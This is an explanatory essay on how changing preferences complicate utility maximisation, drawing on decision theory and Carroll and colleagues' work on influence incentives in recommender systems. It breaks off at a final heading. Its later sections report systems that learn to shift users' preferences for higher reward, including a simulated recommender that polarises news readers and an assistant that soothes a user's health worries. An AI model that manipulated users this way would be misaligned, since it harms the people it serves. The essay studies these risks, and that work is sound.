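# Preference change and utility maximisation: why the best recommendation can stop being best

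## Utility, preference and what counts as a change of preference

A recommender system is software that picks what a person sees next, such as a film, news story, song or short video. Its designers usually judge it by how well its picks match the person's preferences, and they call a recommendation optimal when no other available pick would match them better. This definition works as long as preferences stay the same, but they often change, partly because of what people read and watch. The best recommendation by someone's preferences in January may be a poor one by their preferences in June. If the system's own picks helped cause the change, it is unclear whether to judge the system by the January preferences or the June ones.

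Economists have long argued about changing tastes, and philosophers about how to choose on behalf of one's "changing selves". Pettigrew (2018) opens *Choosing for Changing Selves* by describing a decade spent undecided about adopting a child. Pettigrew currently ranks time with friends above time spent as a parent, but some of those friends reversed that ranking after becoming parents, and Pettigrew might do the same. The difficulty is knowing which ranking should decide the choice. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, now face a version of this problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment methods model a person as having one fixed set of preferences.

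### Utility, policies and horizons

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. To prefer one outcome to another is to rank it higher; the numbers also record how large the gaps are. Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale, and so does "twice as much utility". The order of the outcomes and comparisons between gaps stay the same when the scale changes.

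Most choices have uncertain results, so each outcome's utility has to be weighted by its probability:

expected utility of an option = sum, over all possible states of the world, of (probability of the state if one takes the option) × (utility of the outcome)

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk with the umbrella, 7 to a wet walk with the umbrella and 0 to a wet walk without it. If the chance of rain is 40 per cent, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.6, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 10 = 6. A utility maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, here the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing good means to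 one's ends.

A recommender system makes many choices in a row, and each may affect the situation in which it makes the next. So its designers look for a good policy: a rule saying what the system recommends in each situation. They also have to fix a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the system counts when it maximises. In the usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, the system finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, and lands in a new state with some probability. A reward function R gives each such step a number, which plays the part of utility for that step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

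R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

where H is the horizon. With H = 1 only the immediate reward matters. With a large H it can pay to accept a poor step now for the sake of better ones later.

That sum has a single R, so it assumes that preferences are fixed. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's cognitive state. The same person may then rate the same step differently in March and May. Deciding what belongs in θ is harder, because much besides preference affects how people rate things.

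### Preference change and its lookalikes

A preference change, in the strict sense, is a change in how a person ranks the same fully described outcomes. Requiring the outcomes to be fully described excludes many everyday cases.

The walker hears a new forecast that lowers the chance of rain from 40 per cent to 10. Carrying the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7.9 and leaving it has 9, so the walker leaves it at home. The new information has reversed the walker's choice without changing any of the four utilities.

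What a person wants can also change because their circumstances do. Someone who wanted breakfast at eight does not want another at nine, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that an AI assistant should treat this as a change in what the person values. Breakfast when hungry and breakfast when full are different outcomes, and the person ranked them differently all along.

People's answers are also noisy, varying from one asking to the next even when nothing else about them has changed. A viewer might give a film four stars on Friday, three on Sunday and four again on Monday. Some errors are more systematic. Carroll and colleagues mention a weak chess player whose moves would lead a naive program to infer a wish to lose, and people whose clicks suggest that they "prefer" clickbait.

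Pettigrew's prospective parent fits none of these descriptions. They may know in advance what parents' days are like and still come to rank those days differently. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List (2011) complain that standard models of rational choice leave no room for such a case, since they attribute every change in preference to something the person has learned. In their own model, an option has many features, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. Experience can change which features motivate the person, and therefore how they rank the options, even if they have learned nothing new about them.

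The distinction is easier to define than to detect in data. Suppose a reader moves over a month from long articles to short clips. The reader's preferences may have changed, or the reader may have found out that the articles were badly sourced, started a job with a crowded commute, or kept tapping the clips by mistake after a redesign. A log of clicks looks much the same in all four cases. Carroll and colleagues therefore speak of "cognitive states" rather than preferences. Methods that infer reward functions from behaviour also pick up beliefs, moods and biases, and no one knows how to filter these out reliably. Even with a perfect filter, a designer would have to decide whether to score a recommendation by what the user believes or by what the user would think if correctly informed. The first option would let a system raise its score by misleading people.

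### The proposal that tastes never change

One influential view is that every apparent change of preference is really a change in something else. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposes that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, defined broadly enough to include skills and information.

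Their device is to separate what people buy from what they want. People buy goods, but what they want are "commodities" that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. Music appreciation is one of these. Its quantity M depends on the hours spent listening, t, and on a stock of musical skill, S:

M = M(t, S)

The stock S grows with past listening. As it grows, each hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the cost of a unit of appreciation falls. Stigler and Becker call this cost a shadow price because appreciation has no market price. As the shadow price falls, the listener consumes more appreciation. On their account, the listener has become better at listening and wants appreciation exactly as much as before, whereas the ordinary view is that someone who hears a lot of good music acquires a taste for it.

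Heroin works in the opposite direction, because each dose reduces the user's stock of "euphoric capital", so that producing the same commodity, euphoria, later takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls only a little as the cost rises, heroin use increases while euphoria declines. Habit and fashion get similar explanations. On this account, old people change their ways less than young people because they have fewer years in which to benefit from the effort of learning new ones. Clothes go in and out of style because people's desire for social distinction stays constant, but a style provides it only while it is new.

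Advertising is the case closest to recommendation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker answer that an advertisement changes people's beliefs, correct or not, about how much of some commodity a product will give them, and so changes the commodity's shadow price. If a system led a reader from essays to clips, they would presumably say that the reader had learned what clips offer or had built up a skill at enjoying them.

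Stigler and Becker acknowledge that the hypothesis of fixed tastes cannot be proved directly. They recommend it because "tastes changed" ends an inquiry, and because an economist who can assume any change in tastes can explain anything. This is a fair warning against lazy explanation, but an economist who can posit an unseen commodity and an unseen stock of capital for each awkward case also has plenty of freedom, and a model with changing tastes may fit the same purchases. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* sets out three models in increasing order of generality. In the first, only information changes. In the second, prior beliefs change too. The third, which the fixed-taste hypothesis assumes is never needed, also lets fundamental desires change.

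The assumption that preferences stay fixed affects judgements about welfare. Stigler and Becker note that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the harm and took the drug anyway has higher utility than if someone had prevented it. This follows if a single utility function covers the user's whole life, but not if the drug changes what the user wants, because someone must then decide whether to measure utility by the user's preferences before or after the change.

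### Why redescription leaves the problem in place

Pettigrew grants that constant taste is the right account of some cases. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays should order chocolate on Monday for delivery on Friday. They value the pleasure of eating on both days, and only its source varies. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, used to joke that he did not want to learn to like it because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The reasoning is plainly wrong, because he would no longer hate broccoli once he had learned to like it.

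Aneri, one of Pettigrew's invented characters, is harder to fit. She is choosing between work as a conservation officer and work as a police officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her fairly well as she is. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she expects it to make her value conformity much more, after which it would suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. The best candidate Pettigrew can find for something she values throughout is getting whatever she endorses at the time. We can calculate this by scoring each moment on how far it gives her what she then endorses, and adding up the scores. But by that measure Aneri should join the police, and this would be true however much her values had to change, provided the job suited her slightly better in the end. Pettigrew objects that this gives her present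 values almost no weight.

The same arithmetic goes wrong in the other direction for Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she writes, she will badly want to have finished a book and will care little for the writing itself. Once she has finished, she expects to stop caring about having done so. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so the sum favours not starting. Yet writing the book would hardly be irrational. Pettigrew accepts a repair in which each of Chinara's selves values her whole life and not just its own moment. But this repair combines several different utility functions, which the constant-taste account was supposed to make unnecessary.

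Stigler and Becker wanted to predict behaviour, and a hypothesis can be useful for that even if it fails as a basis for the advice Aneri wants.

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar result formally. One could fold θ into the state s and keep a single reward function that depends on both. If that function scores each step by the preferences held at that step, it is the rule that sends Aneri to the police. If it doesn't specify which preferences score each step, the question of which preferences should count remains open. Carroll and colleagues also prove that this redescription is always possible. Given any way of scoring a whole history of events and preferences, the state can record everything that has happened so far, and the reward can be zero at every step but the last, where it equals the score of the whole history. The result is an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function,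 and its best policies are those that were best by the chosen score. Because this works equally well for every score, it doesn't help in choosing one. They also doubt that anyone could recover a single true utility function beneath the changes, even if one exists.

### Essays and clips

A small invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Once a day for ten days, a system recommends an essay, a short video clip or nothing, and the user always goes along with it. The user has one of two sets of preferences, A or B, with these utilities per day:

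| The system recommends | Utility by version A | Utility by version B |
|---|---|---|
| An essay | 6 | 1 |
| A clip | 4 | 9 |
| Nothing | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The user starts as A. One day of clips makes them B permanently from the next day. Without any clips, they become B on day 6 anyway, so the system can only bring the change forward, by at most four days.

Here, a "version" of a person means the person with the preferences they hold at one time, or under one possible course of events. On day 3 the user is B if the system showed a clip on day 1, and A if it has shown only essays, so the same person on the same date could be either version. We assume that the change from A to B is a real change of preference. B knows nothing about essays that A did not know, is no more tired, and answers just as carefully. Each version's favourite is the other's last choice, and A would rather have nothing than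 a clip.

The table also puts A's and B's numbers on a common scale, so that a point for one counts as much as a point for the other. This is a large assumption, because a utility scale, like a thermometer's, has no natural zero or unit, and neither version's ranking determines one that both must share.

"A clip every day" is a policy in this setting, and so is "an essay while the user is A, a clip once the user is B". A system with a one-day horizon compares three numbers in a single column. If the horizon is ten days, it must also account for how today's recommendation affects which column applies tomorrow.

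## How the best recommendation stops being best

### Ten essays or ten clips

A designer can score a ten-day plan using either column of the table. Ten essays score 60 by A's numbers and 10 by B's, ten clips score 40 by A's and 90 by B's, and ten days of nothing score 45 by both. The best plan by either column is the worst by the other.

Mixing essays and clips doesn't remove the conflict. A plan with k essays and 10 − k clips scores 40 + 2k by A and 90 − 8k by B, so replacing a clip with an essay adds two points by A and subtracts eight by B. Showing an essay while the user is A and a clip once the user is B produces five essays and then five clips, which score 50 by either version. Both versions would prefer this to ten days of nothing, but neither would choose it first. No plan is best by both, because only ten essays reach 60 by A and only ten clips reach 90 by B.

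This would be true even if A's and B's points were worth different amounts. Multiplying all of B's numbers by ten would still leave ten essays as A's first choice and ten clips as B's. A common scale matters only for weighing A's loss against B's gain. The system doesn't have to cause the change in preferences either, since the user becomes B on day 6 even if it recommends nothing.

Preferences can change a good deal without changing which recommendation is best. Suppose B rated an essay at 5 and a clip at 3. B would enjoy essays less than A does, but would still prefer them to a clip or to nothing, and ten essays would be the best plan by both versions' ratings.

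### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues call the general form of this problem a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It is a Markov decision process with a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ. Its transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. A clip shown to A on day 1 therefore both fills that day and turns the user into B from day 2.

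A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, whatever the person's preferences are at that step. For example, the score of 60 for ten essays uses A's numbers for days 6 to 10, even though the user is already B. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that could arise under some policy.

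In their own example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at 100, and he returns to his natural state if the system stops. The system should never show him this material if it follows his natural preferences, even when he would want it, and should always show it if it follows his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, even when he would not want it.

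The numbers give no reason to favour natural Bob, though most readers will side with him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that looks welcome. If the system introduced Bob to opera, which he expects to hate but would come to love, fewer people would insist that it leave him alone. So the correct policy may depend on facts that the model leaves out.

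Writing the preferences into the state does not supply those facts. It lets a program work backwards from day 10 and find the best policy under any given scoring rule. But even the obvious rule, scoring each step by the person's current preferences, involves a choice. The user is A before watching a clip on day 1 and B afterwards. The enlarged state records both, so the day could score either 4 or 9. Carroll and colleagues note that scoring it by the earlier preferences ignores the later ones.

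Their second reason for keeping a separate reward function for each version is that people have preferences about times when they will think differently. For example, someone may object today to a future in which a system manipulates them and they are happy about it. If the model scores each moment only by the preferences held at that moment, it doesn't count this objection.

A designer also needs B's numbers before the user has become B. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning them from other people who are already in that cognitive state. This assumes that different people can share a cognitive state and that these states change in the same way for each person.

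### Plans that people later reject

Economists first studied reversals of this kind in people who plan their own spending. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a consumer who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. At date τ, the consumer chooses the plan with the highest value of

sum, over all dates t, of λ(t − τ) × u(consumption at t)

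Here u is the utility of consumption on the day itself, and λ is a discount function, which gives less weight to days further off. (Strotz uses an integral over continuous time.) The consumer knows exactly what will happen and what they will want. Will they follow the plan?

The best recommendation can stop being best because λ, the weight given to a date, depends on how far away the date is, and this changes as time passes. Strotz gives the example of drinking a glass of champagne on 26 September. If he gives that day extra weight because it is his birthday, the weight is the same whenever he thinks about it, but if the weight depends on how soon the day comes, it rises as the day approaches.

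Suppose someone weights today's utility by 1, tomorrow's by 0.5 and the day after's by 0.4. They can have a small treat on Wednesday, with a utility of 5, or a larger one on Thursday, with a utility of 8. On Tuesday the small treat is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the large one 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so they plan to wait. On Wednesday the small treat is worth 5 and the large one 0.5 × 8 = 4, so they take the small one. They have learned nothing in between and like each treat as much as before.

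Strotz proves that such reversals can be ruled out only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that the person discounts each further day by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, Thursday counts half as much as Wednesday, whether the person is deciding on Tuesday or on Wednesday. Experiments suggest that people do not discount in this way. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, reviews evidence that they often prefer one dollar today to two tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were almost a month away.

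Strotz describes three kinds of planner. The first doesn't notice the problem, and makes a new best plan each day and drops it the next. Strotz calls this person a spendthrift, and later writers say "naive" or "myopic". The second expects to drop the plan and prevents this by precommitting, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz's everyday examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months. The third cannot bind themselves, so they do what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they would not later abandon.

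Strotz also gave a formula for the consistent plan, but it was wrong because it used only the person's current discount rate. As Shefrin recounts, the economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that a planner who foresees their later choices has to take the whole remaining path into account.

Consistent planning has a more serious weakness. Shefrin shows that when people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, some other plan can be better than the consistent one by every utility function they hold over their lifetime. For example, a daily indulgence might add 3 points of pleasure today and take away 4 tomorrow, for someone who gives every day other than today a weight of one half. Indulging today is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so they do it, and they correctly foresee that they will do it every day. But on day 1 of ten, each later indulgence is worth half of 3 − 4, or −0.5, so the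 whole series is worth 1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5, while never indulging is worth 0. The later days' selves would also prefer never to have indulged, since each of them loses 4 points because of the day before. The person has no false beliefs and carries out every plan, yet ends up with a series of indulgences that none of their selves would choose for the ten days as a whole.

### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond moved the discussion beyond spending and saving with an example that Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out as a decision tree. Someone is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. There are three possible outcomes:

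- a: take the drug while it is harmless, then stop
- b: take the drug and become an addict
- c: never take it

At the first decision point, the person ranks a above c and c above b. Refusing the drug leads straight to c. Taking it leads to a second decision point, where they can stop or go on. By then they are addicted, which here means that they prefer b to a.

A naive chooser takes the drug intending to stop (a), but at the second point goes on and ends up with b, which they ranked last at the start. A "sophisticated" chooser, Hammond's name for Strotz's consistent planner, foresees that they would go on at the second point. Since a is not really available, they choose between b and c, and refuse the drug (c). The philosopher Edward McClennen later described a third type, the resolute chooser, who takes the drug and then stops because that was the plan, even though they would now rather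 go on. Resolute choice gets the best outcome by the original ranking, but in the case of addiction many people can't stick to the plan.

Hammond did not separate tastes that change by themselves from tastes that the person's own actions change. He cared about the reversal, and the same strategies apply in both cases. But those strategies are all ways to get what the person wants at the first decision point, given what they will want later. They leave open whether the later wants deserve any weight. With a drug, hardly anyone takes the addict's side. Suppose instead that someone would enjoy one summer of rock climbing but refuses to start, because they would come to love it and give it all their weekends. Their decision tree is the same as in the drug case, but their refusal is much harder to admire.

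### Changing discount rates and changing tastes

Strotz's consumer and the user who turns from A into B both reject their earlier plans, but for different reasons. The user's utility function u changes. The consumer's u stays fixed and only the distance to each date changes, so a single rule, known from the start, explains both Tuesday's ranking and Wednesday's.

Steady discounting therefore prevents the first kind of reversal but not the second. The ten-day totals for essays and clips give every day a weight of 1, which is Strotz's formula with k = 1, so neither version is impatient, yet they still disagree about all ten days.

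The two kinds also require different evidence. A user who plans each morning to read an essay but watches clips each night may only be giving in to immediate temptation. If so, they will plan to read essays again the next morning, and will choose essays if asked about next month. A user who has become B will choose clips for next month too. Asking about a distant date might therefore distinguish these two users, but a record of what they watch at night can't.

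Strotz relied on something similar when he asked whose wishes a government should respect. He thought that consumer sovereignty, letting consumers decide for themselves, loses its meaning here, since a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He suggested trusting people to divide their resources between dates that are all at least a couple of years away. In his example, Mr Smith in the mid-1950s was as good a judge as anyone of how to divide resources between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970. This makes sense for impatience, because the pull of the present does not distort a choice between two distant dates. But distance does not make A more impartial, since A would choose essays for day 100 as firmly as for day 1.

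Precommitment is also easier to justify when the problem is impatience than when preferences change. If users could block clips in advance, A would do so on day 1. The ten days would then score 60 by A, instead of the 50 A gets when B takes over on day 6, but the score by B would fall from 50 to 10. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict in which Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. She might use the same words whether she is only hungry or has reconsidered how much health matters to her. In the first case, this is the kind of request she wanted the assistant to refuse. In the second, refusing would hold her to preferences she no longer has.

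### When the choice causes the change

Some changes of preference will happen whatever a person does. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* gives two examples that support opposite conclusions about which preferences should decide. In one, you love Disney's water parks and can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one, but you know that you will have lost interest by then. Joining seems pointless, so your later preferences should decide. In the other, you are a liberal on immigration who expects to become illiberal over the next twenty years, and you can choose today the immigration policy your country will adopt when that time is up. According to the post, you should choose the liberal policy, because you regard your future view as mistaken. Standard decision theory doesn't specify which of a person's utility functions to use.

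In these examples, your later preferences are the same whichever option you choose. But when you decide whether to emigrate, or whether to have a child, your choice also helps determine the preferences by which you will later judge it.

*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) describes a case in which you are deciding whether to get married. If you marry, you will prefer being unmarried, and if you stay unmarried, you will prefer being married. People often advise one another to choose what they will be glad of afterwards. Suppose this means choosing an option that you will rank above the alternatives once you have taken it. Neither option meets this test, so the advice rules out both, even though you have to take one.

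Choices like this are self-defeating because each option makes the person prefer the other one. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and his ambition will stay unfulfilled unless his AI assistant encourages him to start. If it does and he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and want to leave it.

In a self-confirming choice, by contrast, each option makes the person prefer that same option. Some people who now want no children would be glad to have them if they became parents, and equally glad not to have them if they didn't. Similarly, Bob will be glad afterwards whether the system leaves him alone or makes him a conspiracy theorist. The advice to choose what one will be glad of therefore supports both options.

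With two options, X and Y, there are only four possibilities:

| Kind of choice | After X, the person prefers | After Y, the person prefers | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on X | X | X | X |
| Agreement on Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Self-confirming | X | Y | Both |
| Self-defeating | Y | X | Neither |

The advice picks out one option only in the first two rows, where both later versions of the person already agree, so it never determines which option to choose when they disagree.

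Someone who will be glad either way may be right to toss a coin when making some choices of career or city. But if this held for every choice, nobody would have any reason beforehand to object to a system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though Bob now rates becoming one at −100. Tossing a coin is no better in the self-defeating case, since a person might be only slightly sorry to have married but miserable to have stayed single. Bykvist proposes comparing how the person would feel about each life while leading it.

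The advice also depends on how long afterwards the user is asked. Suppose one policy gives the user ten essays over ten days and another gives them ten clips, and we ask at different times which they would rather have for the whole ten days. On the evening of day 1 the user is still A under either policy, so they prefer the essays. By day 3 they are still A under the essay policy but have become B under the clip policy, so they prefer whichever they got. By day 10 they are B under both policies and prefer the clips. A company that surveyed its users on day 3 would find them satisfied with either policy, and could not tell from the survey that the two groups had been alike on day 1.

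## Why maximising satisfaction over time rewards changing the user

Suppose the company goes further and trains its recommender on its users' daily ratings. The score for a run of days is then a sum in which each day's rating comes from the user as they are on that day:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here θ₀ is the user's cognitive state at the first step, θ₁ their state at the next, and so on. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward. They argue that the many recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens choices that bring reward, already maximise something close to it. Their reward is usually a click, which reflects what the user wants at the moment of clicking.

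Each recommendation receives a rating now and also helps determine the preferences behind the user's later ratings. A system can therefore raise total satisfaction either by finding things the user rates highly or by changing the user into someone who gives higher ratings.

With a one-day horizon, the recommender in the essays-and-clips example shows A an essay, which scores 6 against 4 for a clip. With a two-day horizon, two essays score 12 and two clips score 4 + 9 = 13, because the first clip turns the user into B, who gives the second clip a 9. An essay followed by a clip scores 10, and a clip followed by an essay scores 5. The best two-day plan is therefore two clips, which score two points less than two essays on day 1 and three points more on day 2.

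Over ten days, showing clips from the start scores 4 + 9 × 9 = 85. A recommender that maximises only the current day's score shows essays for five days and then, once the user has become B unaided, clips for five days, for a total of 75. The extra ten points come entirely from making the user B four days earlier.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would under a policy that always does nothing. Left alone, the user here is A until day 5 and B from day 6. The only policy that scores 85 makes them B from day 2, so the objective creates an influence incentive.

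This can happen without anyone intending it. Training tries out policies and keeps the ones with higher totals, so the program can end up with the policy that scores 85 without representing A or B. The definition of an influence incentive also covers influence that is purely a side effect. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for choosing at random. If random choices shift people's preferences, that objective creates an influence incentive too. Other researchers reserve the term for cases where the influence is a means to a higher score, as it is with the clips.

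Measuring satisfaction more accurately would not remove the incentive either. B's rating of 9 is sincere, so the common criticism that clicks are a poor guide to satisfaction does not apply here. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, and she ends up truly satisfied but eating badly.

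The incentive to influence someone can exist even when every version of them would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person's ordinary self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their influenced self gives ratings of 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15. Influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self gives higher ratings to everything. This result depends on the assumption, built into the real-time total without argument, that a point from one self is worth as much as a point from the other.

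### The horizon theorem

Influencing a user often lowers satisfaction at first. Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, so the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a person with two possible reward functions, A and B. The person starts with A and switches to B only if the system takes a particular influencing action. The change is permanent, and the model is deterministic.

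Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step when a policy runs for ever. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, starting just after the change to B) − max r̄(π₀, starting as A) > ε

for some positive ε, where π₀ ranges over all the policies that never cause the change, then for every sufficiently long horizon the real-time objective creates an influence incentive. In words, if the system can do better on average with B than it ever could with A, then a long enough horizon makes it optimal to turn A into B.

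The proof relies on the change taking a fixed number of steps, so the satisfaction lost in making it is also fixed, while the benefit recurs at every later step. As the horizon grows, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and the total lead over the best policy that leaves A alone grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

The essays-and-clips example fits the theorem if the user no longer becomes B on their own. B then yields 9 points a day and A yields 6, so over H days clips lead essays by 9H − 5 − 6H = 3H − 5 points. Clips are 2 points behind after one day, 1 point ahead after two days and 25 ahead after ten. In the original example, the lead stops growing at ten points because the user would have been B from day 6 anyway.

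The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Influencing Bob is still optimal even though he can change back, which the theorem assumes cannot happen. The theorem also does not specify how long "sufficiently long" is. If B were easier to please by 0.01 points a day and the change lost 50 points, making up the loss would take 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years. If B is no easier to please than A, the theorem does not apply.

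### Three effects of a longer horizon

Some researchers have recommended that designers keep horizons short, while others have described harmful influence that appears at a horizon of one step, or that a longer horizon removes. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system that trains on five-step episodes cannot learn a strategy that takes ten. It gives influence more time to make up for any satisfaction lost at first. It also includes in the total any satisfaction lost later because of the influence.

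One of their constructed cases shows all three. The system decides at the start whether to influence someone or leave them alone, and can't change that decision later. Leaving them alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 each step after that. The person's reward function changes only after the first step.

| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from leaving alone | Best choice |
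|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 (no change yet) | 1 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

A designer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive to influence the user that exists at horizons from 6 to 15. Carroll and colleagues also give a contrived example in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but no even one.

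Clickbait is a familiar example of influence that a short horizon rewards. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. Suppose that clickbait scores 8 and honest news scores 6 with a trusting reader, that clickbait scores 1 and news scores 3 with a disillusioned reader, and that a day of honest news restores trust. A recommender with a one-day horizon shows the trusting reader clickbait, because 8 is more than 6. Over two days, clickbait followed by news scores 11 and two days of news score 12. The best two-day plan is news followed by clickbait, which scores 14, because the loss of trust comes after the plan ends. If the recommender makes a new two-day plan every morning, it only carries out the first day of each plan, so it always shows news.

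Disillusionment is arguably a change in what the reader believes about the site, not in what they want to read. Carroll and colleagues count it because they define cognitive states to include beliefs. They also need a do-nothing policy for comparison. Since a news site always shows something, they treat honest news as the default, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could also let a recommender learn slower strategies, such as building an addictive habit, that it would never find with a one-day horizon.

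It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by how much it predicted they would add to the viewer's watch time for the whole session. The system optimised only one choice at a time, but its prediction included everything the viewer would watch afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a company that keeps retraining such a predictor on data from its latest version ends up with the policy that a long-horizon learner would have found. In practice, prediction errors, changing audiences and rules that add variety to the recommendations may prevent this.

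### A recommender that learned to polarise

The theorem assumes that the system finds the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find one that works by changing people. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earns one point per click. There are five types of user, whose initial chances of clicking are:

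| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans's model includes one way that recommendations can change people. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, and likewise for right-wing users shown left-wing articles. They based this on survey experiments in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

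The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and gradually corrects its estimates. It recorded only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked, and had no variable for political opinions.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which was enough to identify the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. It then showed left-wing articles for the second half, when the users were more likely to click them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, who could not be polarised in the model, mostly got centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with user types it had not been trained on.

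A simple calculation shows why the opposing articles came early. Suppose each one multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by 1.1. Showing one in place of a left-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks now, but raises the later chance from 0.40 to 0.44. Each later left-wing article then gains 0.04 expected clicks, so it takes eight of them to make up for the loss. The swap is therefore worth making in the second quarter of a 30-article session, but not near the end.

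Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with random recommendations and with a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had the best record. The simple rule earned about as much as the learned policy. So polarising users brought little or no extra reward, yet the algorithm learned much the same policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. The simple rule also showed some opposing articles by chance, so it was not a baseline entirely free of influence. Because the polarising effect was part of the model, the simulation is evidence about what the algorithm will exploit, not about how people react to news.

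*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by an earlier version of the same work, modelled users differently and got a different result. It placed them on a continuous scale from far left to far right. Content close to their views drew them towards it, opposing content pushed them away, and bored users could leave. A recommender rewarded only for clicks and penalised for losing a user gathered people into moderate clusters on each side instead of pushing them to the extremes, and got clicks on 60 per cent of its recommendations. A recommender that earned points only for clicks on extreme content did push users outwards and got clicks on 59 per cent, while one that earned points only for clicks on moderate content got 51 per cent.

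The theorem suggests why the two simulations differ. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, polarised users click more, so the system can get more clicks by polarising users. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on how close an article is to the user's views, whatever those views are. An extremist shown extreme articles clicks about as often as a moderate shown moderate ones, so changing users' views brings no lasting gain in clicks.

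### Changing the user and tampering with the reward

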